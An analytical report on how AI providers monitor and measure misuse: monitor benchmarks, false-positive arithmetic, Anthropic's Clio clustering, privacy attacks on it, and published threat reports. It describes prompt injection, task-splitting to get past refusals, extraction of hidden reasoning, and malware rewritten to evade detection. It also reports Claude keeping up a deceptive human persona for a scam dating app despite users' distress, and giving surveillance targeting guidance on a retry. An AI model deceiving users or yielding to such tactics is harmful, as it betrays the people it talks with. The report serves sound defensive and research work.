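In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi focused mainly on timing. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 configurations of text monitors on them. In some transcripts, the user's harmful purpose becomes clear only over a series of requests. In others, the user is innocent, and a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email (prompt injection).

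Each harmful transcript has a labeled harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and forwards the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within this window. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, while a flag at message 71 would come after the agent had already sent the passwords.

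The researchers also reported AUC, a conventional measure that ignores timing. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing yields 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on gradually emerging harm and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on prompt injection, largely because the harmless transcripts in that test contain the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones and differ mainly in that the agent refuses to follow them.

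Every monitor was poor at timing its flags when harm emerged gradually. A monitor can therefore be very good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones and still flag the harmful ones at the wrong moment. A language model wrote many of the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, so the transcripts are partly artificial.

### What the rates mean when misuse is rare

Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors a false positive rate of up to 10%, and Alfano and colleagues aimed for at most 5%. Either rate would be a serious problem for a large provider. In a hypothetical set of 10 million sessions, 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. A detector that catches 93.1% of the harmful sessions and also flags 5% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones would produce 931 correct flags and 499,950 false ones, so only about 1 flag in 538 would be right.

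In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Because b is tiny, the result depends much more on the false positive rate, f, than on the detection rate, d. Raising the detection rate to 100% would improve the share of correct flags only from 1 in 538 to about 1 in 501, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it.

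The example treats both figures from the study as shares of sessions, but the 93.1% is a share of chunks and the 5% is a share of traces. The table repeats the calculation with other rates that Alfano and colleagues measured, all of them per trace or session.

| Rates used | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.1% detected, 5% false positives (mixed units) | 931 | 499,950 | 1 in 538 |
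| 94.1% detected, 5.44% false positives (test traces) | 941 | 543,946 | 1 in 579 |
| 94.1% detected, 0.56% false positives (ordinary coding sessions) | 941 | 55,994 | 1 in 61 |
| 80.2% detected, 0.09% false positives (ordinary coding sessions, stricter threshold) | 802 | 8,999 | 1 in 12 |

The large differences arise mostly because the harmless traces in the test set were deliberately difficult, while the coding sessions were ordinary work by real users. A provider whose customers mostly write web applications could expect rates closer to those in the lower rows, but one that serves many security companies could not. The rate in the last row is also uncertain, because 0.09% is only three false alarms in 3,217 sessions.

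### How a second stage changes the sum

Providers can reduce false alarms by sending flagged sessions to a slower, more accurate detector. If it keeps 90% of the 931 correct flags and 1% of the 499,950 false ones, 838 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones remain, so roughly 1 in 7 is right. At five minutes per flag, human review would take about 490 hours, compared with about 41,700 hours without the second detector. The second detector would also miss 93 of the cases that the first one correctly flagged.

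The 1% may be too optimistic, because sessions that one detector misclassifies are likely to be hard for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions in Google's test, although it flagged very few ordinary prompts. If the second stage kept 14% of the false flags, only about 1 in 85 of the remaining flags would be correct. It therefore helps if the two detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text monitor agreed less closely than those of two text monitors, and that combining a probe with a text monitor worked better than combining two text monitors.

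Anthropic's final system runs a probe on all traffic, runs a text monitor on traffic the probe scores as suspicious, and combines the two scores. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it in a shadow deployment, meaning it processed real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text monitor, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about one-fortieth as much computing power as the single text monitor the team had tried earlier.

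At those rates, 10 million exchanges would produce 550,000 referrals to the text monitor and 5,000 final flags. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges included a request for help with such weapons, and the system caught them all, 1 in 5 flags would be correct. The share of correct flags could be much lower, since such requests may be far rarer.

In Google's version, the probe alone classifies the clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and only the uncertain ones go to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that this made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. OpenAI has also used two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier picks out anything related to a high-risk topic such as biology, and a more expensive one then examines it.

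### What laboratory tests cannot show about live traffic

A test set contains far more misuse than real traffic does, so it can't be used to estimate the base rate. In the original example, if 1 session in 1,000 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, the same detector would be right in about 1 of every 55 flags.

Error rates also change when the traffic differs from the test material. With its thresholds fixed, the Iris probe caught 97.8% of harmful synthetic traces and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. On traces from real deployment, it caught 92.5% of the harmful ones and flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues had real traces to learn from, but a provider launching a new product may have none, and its users' habits can change after the test.

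Attackers change their behaviour too. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the Iris probe cut the share that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it. Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

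A detector that does well in controlled tests can also miss misuse in deployment because it is switched off. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors during an 11-month lapse.

The amount of misuse a detector misses in practice is the hardest thing to measure. The shadow deployment gives an upper limit for false alarms but not for missed cases. A system that flags 0.05% of all traffic cannot be wrongly flagging much more than 0.05% of the harmless part. Counting missed cases would require checking a random sample of unflagged conversations, and if 1 in 10,000 were harmful, finding 100 would mean checking about a million. Existing detectors do miss some misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, Claude's assessments of its own conversations have revealed large-scale misuse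 that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

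## Studying millions of conversations in aggregate

In aggregate usage analysis, AI models summarise conversations and sort them into groups to help staff look for misuse that detectors miss. Staff normally see only the groups. This is faster than having them read a million random chats, and it intrudes less on people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic built an aggregate analysis system called Clio in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

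### From conversations to clusters

Each analysis starts with a random sample of either conversations or Claude's replies. When Anthropic sampled replies, it kept the conversation around each one. Sampling replies favours long conversations, because one with forty replies is about forty times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply. A scammer who does everything in one long conversation would therefore be easier to find in a sample of replies.

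A small Claude model then answers questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave private details out of the answers. Ordinary software answers the simplest questions, such as how many messages the conversation contains.

The system counts multiple-choice and numerical answers directly. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centre points, k, and assigns each answer to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its answers and reassigns all the answers, repeating these two steps until little changes. This can produce thousands of groups, or clusters.

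A larger Claude model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and short description for the cluster. It also groups the clusters into broader categories, so analysts can start with a few dozen categories and work down to individual clusters.

In an example Anthropic gives from the public WildChat collection, a user wanted a caption for a video about why local small businesses should use video marketing. The model summarised this as a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing, which is slightly wrong. The summary went into a cluster about social media captions, then into a wider group about social media content, and then into one about digital marketing. An analyst looking at the top level would see only that some people use the chatbot for marketing.

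Several checks protect privacy. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then scores each cluster description from 1 to 5, with lower scores for those that could identify someone more closely, and removes those that reveal private information. For example, a request for a jingle for a named start-up would score 2 and be removed, while a detail that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people would score 3 and be kept.

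All this is cheap. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### How well the 2024 version worked

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known subjects, such as financial planning. Clio formed its own small clusters and then matched each to one of the 20 subjects. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and was more than 92% accurate in every language.

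Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of chats about 18 harmful or inappropriate subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Anthropic thinks this was partly because some subjects overlapped and partly because Claude was reluctant to engage with the material, which probably also made the artificial chats worse. Neither set mixed ordinary subjects with troubling ones, so the results don't show how often Clio would confuse the two.

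Staff also checked 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was with long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes omitted requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of clusters, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in the cluster where Clio had put them.

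The privacy test covered 5,000 conversations. An automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The checker was right 98% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

These figures describe the Claude 3 and 3.5 models that Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that the 2024 accuracy tests covered only conversation topics. It advises against citing them to support judgements about how Claude behaved or how a user felt. Judging whether a user means harm is arguably the same kind of judgement.

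### Finding abuse that no single chat reveals

For safety work, Anthropic lifts several of the privacy limits. It keeps small clusters and skips the automated privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. It also includes part of its API traffic but excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many accounts. Asking for keywords breaks no rule, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to an automated network using the free version of Claude to generate spam, and they banned it. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt structure. Anthropic does not usually ban people for a single explicit request, but it banned these accounts because they were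 coordinated. Heavy traffic from several other accounts turned out to come from unauthorised resellers.

Some of these networks used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed. Clio still grouped them because it compares meanings. Staff review a suspicious cluster before they act on it, and Clio does not trigger bans by itself.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it did not know what kind of abuse to expect, such as after it launched the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Before the 2024 US elections, it used Claude to find conversations about American politics, then clustered them. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

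Anthropic can also use Clio to find errors in existing classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample seemed, from 1 to 5. The team compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Clusters with low ratings but many flags suggested false alarms, which is how Anthropic noticed the problems with CVs and Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers had also flagged programming questions about security and networks, and harmless chats about choosing a profile picture.

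Clusters with high ratings but few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing cases. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests they missed, so a missed flag doesn't always mean the user got what they wanted.

This comparison assumes Claude's ratings are correct. They agreed fairly well with human ratings of the 200 conversations that staff had checked (rank correlation 0.84). But if Claude and the classifiers both miss the same kind of harm, a cluster of conversations involving it will look harmless on both measures.

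Clustering is best at finding repeated misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that it is not useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. The algorithm assigns every conversation to a cluster, so one request for help with a poison could easily be grouped with ordinary chemistry questions and missed.

### The 2026 pilot

In 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies for the system. They were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these studies were the first public independent ones of an AI company's own usage data.

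Each research group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats. METR studied Claude Code sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The researchers received only counts and cluster descriptions, never raw text. Anthropic's staff read these first and, under limited review rights, edited or removed a few. Anthropic then published the same data for anyone to use.

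Anthropic says the samples came only from individual plans and included no Team, Enterprise or API data. They therefore leave out several important routes for misuse, such as stolen API keys and distillation through the API. Most of the hackers Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, but only METR's sample covers that product. A careful hacker might also decline to share data for training, and would then be missing from METR's sample.

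None of the groups set out to measure misuse. In the Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of the conversations they could assess involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo, and another 12% were high-stakes. The high-stakes category includes contracts, regulatory filings and financial decisions. These conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. A monitor that treated long conversations about serious matters as suspicious would therefore flag many people doing their jobs.

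The Stanford team's preparations also show how much a model's labels depend on the wording of its instructions. For each question, the team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a Claude model. At first the labels agreed only 56% of the time. The team rewrote the instructions until the model matched all of their labels on the same conversations. This shows that the instructions improved, but it is weak evidence that the model would label new conversations correctly. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right only three times in four would label all ten correctly about once in 18 attempts.

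The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Anthropic reports an early finding that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Some may have been trying to get around a refusal, while others may have thought Claude had misread a harmless request. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save, partly from Claude's guesses about how long tasks would take without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. Time savings are a kind of uplift, but METR did not set out to measure them for misuse. Neither group had finished its write-up by early December 2026.

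Some clusters still showed misuse, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic shared most of these clusters with the researchers and passes such aggregate findings to its Safeguards team.

### Testing the privacy protections

Before publishing the pilot data, Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users or organisations, or learn something sensitive about them. According to Anthropic, the lab did not identify any users.

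The testers linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project. When many people use the same tool, a cluster description can repeat phrases or details specific to it. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy violation because the testers could not connect the project's use to any identifiable person or organisation. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which should make identification harder but will also hide more small-scale misuse from outside researchers.

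Simple subtraction can sometimes reveal a number that the system has withheld. Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations and the system sorts each into low, medium or high frustration. It reports 70% low and 29% medium, and withholds the figure for high because too few users fall into that category. The missing number is easy to work out:

100 − 70 − 29 = 1

So exactly one conversation showed high frustration. A reader can work this out only if every conversation must go into one of the listed categories and only one figure is missing. If the system had withheld both "high" and "very high", a reader would learn only that the two add up to one. Anthropic does not treat a recovered count as a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn something about an identifiable person or group. Here, a reader learns that someone was highly frustrated, but not who.

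Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the Imperial test does not rule out a more determined attack. They built their own copy of Clio, filled it with public chats and artificial medical ones, then planted conversations designed to expose a chosen patient. Knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always correct. An automated privacy check like Clio's failed to catch major leaks.

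Anthropic considers doing this to the real system possible but extremely difficult, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be picked up in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study's design in advance. They also point out that malicious users have already sent Claude huge numbers of messages.

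The 65% figure assumes that the patient's chat is in the sample. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a thousand, even a perfect attack on a particular chat would fail 999 times out of 1,000. The risk to any one person would then be small, but this protection depends on chance and weakens as samples grow. Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal, and they name URANIA as a system that provides them. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that such guarantees were difficult to apply to Clio because it produces descriptions in free text.

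### Why the results can misstate misuse

Errors can arise when Claude has to answer a question about every conversation, including those the question doesn't apply to. In Anthropic's example, the question is about each user's attitude to running, and Claude labels someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running because they seem to prefer sitting still. Similarly, if researchers ask what is wrong with each conversation, Claude will report a problem in all of them, and thousands of ordinary chats will end up in clusters named after problems. Researchers can avoid this by allowing "nothing notable" as an answer, or by running a separate classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags.

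The descriptions also tend to overstate harm. The model that writes them has instructions to slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This makes sense for staff who are looking for abuse, because checking a harmless cluster takes little effort and missing a harmful one could do serious harm, but it is misleading in a study of how common abuse is. Anthropic warns that the descriptions may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Cluster titles also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations, so counting every conversation in a cluster as misuse will probably overstate the total.

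Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one behaviour across several clusters. The system also merges some clusters that are too small to report, even if their subjects differ. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. If someone plans a birthday party and then asks for a phishing email, the phishing may not be counted, or the whole conversation may count as phishing.

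For these reasons, Anthropic strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends using fixed categories to count harms and clusters to understand what each category contains.

Sorting conversations into fixed categories still produces false alarms when misuse is rare. If 250 of 250,000 conversations (0.1%) involved phishing, a model that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 2,723 conversations, nearly eleven times the true number.

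Researchers who know the model's error rates can correct for this. If r is the reported share, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the true share is:

(r − f) ÷ (d − f)

With the figures above, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, the correct share. But the result is very sensitive to f, the false positive rate. If the researchers put f at 0.9% instead of 1%, they would get about 0.21%, more than double the true share. Measuring f that precisely would take many thousands of hand-checked conversations, far more than the 200 whose summaries Anthropic's staff checked in 2024.

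Aggregate analysis can also undercount misuse. The privacy rules remove small clusters, where unusual kinds of misuse would appear. A summary records only what the user asked for, and a scammer's request for a translation can look the same as anyone else's.

### What OpenAI's usage research covers

OpenAI's published usage research does not measure misuse. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as translation, tutoring or recipes, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the messages.

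None of the 24 categories is for harmful or prohibited requests. A request for a phishing email would probably count as personal writing, and a request for malware as computer programming.

The sample also leaves out accounts that OpenAI had banned, which is reasonable in a study of ordinary use but removes much of the misuse OpenAI already knew about. It also excludes deleted conversations, people who said they were under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and anyone who had opted out of training. Adding a category for misuse would therefore not be enough, because it would mostly count misuse that had not led to a ban, among users who let OpenAI train on their messages.

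OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, work use, country, age group and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. It includes only individual ChatGPT plans and leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hackers seem to favour Anthropic's coding agent, and if they also favour OpenAI's, the data leaves out the product most relevant to hacking. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) adds data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Anthropic's recent research has a similar focus. *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions to find out which fields and tasks people use Claude for.

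An earlier version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains how the company produced the Signals figures up to December 2025. It sampled 100,000 conversations a month, again without banned accounts, and added a small amount of random noise to the results. This technique, differential privacy, keeps any one person's messages from noticeably changing the published figures. The noise can make the figures for small categories useless. An error of 50 hardly matters in a category of 20,000 messages, but it is larger than the entire count in a category of 30. The October 2026 version of the page, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), refers readers to a separate document for the methods.

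Anthropic's open-ended questions can reveal misuse that nobody asked about, which OpenAI's fixed list can't do, but a fixed list is better for comparing one month with the next. To measure misuse, a study would need a fixed category for it, a sample that included banned accounts, and enough human checking to establish the error rates, and none of these studies has all three.

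## What published misuse cases show

Since the companies' usage studies don't count misuse, most of what the public knows about it comes from threat reports. A provider's own investigators write these reports, choosing a few of the operations they have stopped. Almost nobody else can see the underlying chats, so outsiders can check only the parts of a case that left traces elsewhere, such as a fake news site.

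### How providers choose and edit their cases

OpenAI's February 2026 report described each case in four parts: the actor, their behavior, what the model produced for them, and their impact. It covered seven cases: two scams, four covert influence operations, and a set of accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. The June 2025 report by Nimmo and colleagues covered ten cases.

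OpenAI's later reports are narrower. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. In August, OpenAI described scams run from the Cambodian city of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. That month it also banned Russian accounts that had promoted a dubious think tank, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026). OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

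Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, then a much longer one in September 2026. The last covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that range from scams to weapons development. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They include nine influence operations and only one scam network, but these counts don't measure how common each kind of misuse is.

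The AI Threat Tracker from Google's threat intelligence group has a wider scope, covering attackers' use of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. It therefore reports on Google's own users and also surveys the criminal market.

Providers say more about what the culprits did than about how they found the case. Anthropic's nine influence cases are a partial exception. Two began with outside tips, one from the research group All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned Kenyan network returning to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic credits the other seven to its own detection and investigations, usually without naming the signal that led to the discovery.

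The companies also hold back names and technical details. OpenAI blacks out victims' details in its screenshots. In the biology cases, Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, because identifying the scientists or their labs could expose them to harm.

### The dating-app network

Anthropic's one scam case involves a Chinese studio that used Claude to build its dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person.

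American customers swiped through a mix of AI personas and real people, whom the studio paid as gig workers. Each customer had a limited number of matches and messages and could buy more with in-app coins, so the studio had a reason to keep customers talking.

The studio instructed Claude never to admit it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The gig workers did what Claude couldn't, making live video calls and following customers on social media, which made the whole app seem genuine. A small model from another company proposed three replies, and the worker tapped one. When no worker was free, the software could invent likes and profile visits or play a recorded "video". It also tracked which customers had begun to suspect a bot.

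Almost none of this was visible in the conversations. Legitimate companion apps also tell a model to stay in character, but their customers know they are talking to an AI. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which a customer disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude stayed in character even though its reasoning had identified the harm.

The studio reached Claude through Chinese resellers that rotated its access, using many throwaway organisations and its own employees' accounts. Anthropic lists an American proxy server that carried the operation's traffic, several web domains, a Google Cloud server and two mobile app packages. Developer documents showed that the apps behaved differently while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and that they disguised their shared code.

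Anthropic doesn't say which of these clues came first. It says it often stops accounts from Chinese proxy networks through general checks for account abuse, so the first flag may have had nothing to do with dating. It also doesn't say how many of the 25,000 people paid, or how much, so the figures show the size of the operation but not how much damage it did.

A romance scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" left very different evidence. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where scammers demanded larger and larger payments for "missions". The group also used ChatGPT for office work. It translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and wrote daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum to aim for in the final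 demand. In one request for tax advice, a user gave their occupation as "scammer". Material like this is much easier for a text classifier to detect.

These office records are also OpenAI's main evidence of the damage, and suggest that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and scam workers who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI also seems to have converted a demand for 20.5 million rupiah incorrectly, giving it as $12,000 when it was worth about $1,200.

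Other cases have better support from outside sources. OpenAI banned a second group that posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime centre and offered to recover money people had already lost to scams. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had publicly warned about it.

### Influence operations and their audiences

Both companies rate covert influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is for content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread.

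Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. The Category Four case was a Russian operation that broadcast daily through a radio station in the Central African Republic. A French advertising agency reached only Category Two, despite having about 70 fake news sites and at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

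AI made the articles easy to write but did not bring them readers. Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed the material. OpenAI saw a similar pattern on social media, where some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more than the text. The two companies have different users and separate investigators, so their agreement makes this one of the better-supported findings in the threat reports. However, Anthropic stopped some operations before they had time to build an audience, which partly explains their low reach.

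An operation can also reach many people even if AI did little of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI put a Russian operation in Latin America in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They ran a fake research centre, but much of what it published seems to have been original work by Latin American employees. These employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

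A company's own interests may affect which operations it writes about. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers two campaigns that it rated Category One, and most of their posts got little or no engagement. One campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other was linked to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI argues that the campaigns matter because they show which messages Chinese operators are testing, and it acknowledges that Americans were already concerned about energy prices. But OpenAI needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China.

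### Hacking, surveillance and what a ban leaves behind

In most of the hacking cases from September 2026, AI agents carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. One Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rewrite the malware until the products no longer detected it. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist ran Claude on stolen API keys for a month. Criminals who broke into companies to steal data sometimes began taking it in bulk within hours of getting in.

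Outsiders have confirmed parts of Anthropic's accounts. Microsoft described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account. In a surveillance case, Anthropic's findings closely matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023.

Anthropic also reports several failures of its safeguards. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less consistently when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a police report, but when the user tried again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic could have left these episodes out, so including them makes the rest of its reporting somewhat more believable.

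An account ban can come too late to undo what the user has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so the ban ended the design work but did not affect the platform. Before they were banned, weapons engineers in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Anthropic calls such operations "disrupted" when it has banned every account it could link to them, a narrower meaning than many readers would assume.

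### The study of 832 banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts banned for hacking comes closest to providing statistics in this material. Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators identified the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, the researchers summarised the activity, picked out the attack techniques in the summary and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

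Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one hacked machine to others on the same network (lateral movement).

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much impact the activity had or could have had. They added the points instead of multiplying them so that a zero in one part would not make the whole score zero. Someone who builds working malware can therefore score highly even with no known victim.

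Accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The way the score is calculated probably explains some of this gap, because a hacker moving around a victim's network has usually had some impact already.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also write that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but a change in shares within a selected sample can't establish that.

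The 67.3% describes a sample of only well-documented accounts, not Claude's users as a whole or even all the hackers Anthropic banned. Malware writers may be overrepresented, because someone who spends weeks on a piece of malware leaves far more to analyse than someone Anthropic bans after two requests.

Calculating a rate for all users would require the total number of accounts and an estimate of how many hackers went unnoticed. If Claude had 50 million users (an invented figure), 560 malware writers would be about 1 in 89,000. The true share could be many times higher, because the 560 don't include the banned accounts that the researchers left out or any hackers Anthropic never caught.

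The sample suggests how unusual the published cases are. Few of the 832 accounts used AI to move around inside a victim's network, while agents took an active part in most of the hacking operations Anthropic described three months later. Hackers may have changed their habits, since the later cases run to August 2026. But Anthropic picked those cases because they were striking, so they are a poor guide to what the typical banned hacker does.

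### Rival developers copying models

By September 2026, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers of distillation, starting with its first disclosure in February. It published the volume of traffic it observed for five of them. These figures cover different periods, so the table also includes a daily average. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the average is calculated as if the traffic ran through all of May, June and July.

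| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

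Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy programmer using a coding agent might produce that many. The accounts stood out more as a group than individually, partly because Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request.

That prompt told Claude to write out the reasoning it does before answering. This reasoning is valuable training material, and Claude normally shows only a summary of it. One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

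Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, according to Anthropic. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days, while its customers believed they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic therefore received confidential material from people who had never chosen to use its services, including a user who was analysing surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. The traffic DeepSeek relayed included working passwords for a Russian government database.

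The other two developers' activity is harder to measure. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and a provider cannot tell from its logs who later buys a transcript. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller, apparently to collect the reseller's customer exchanges with American models.

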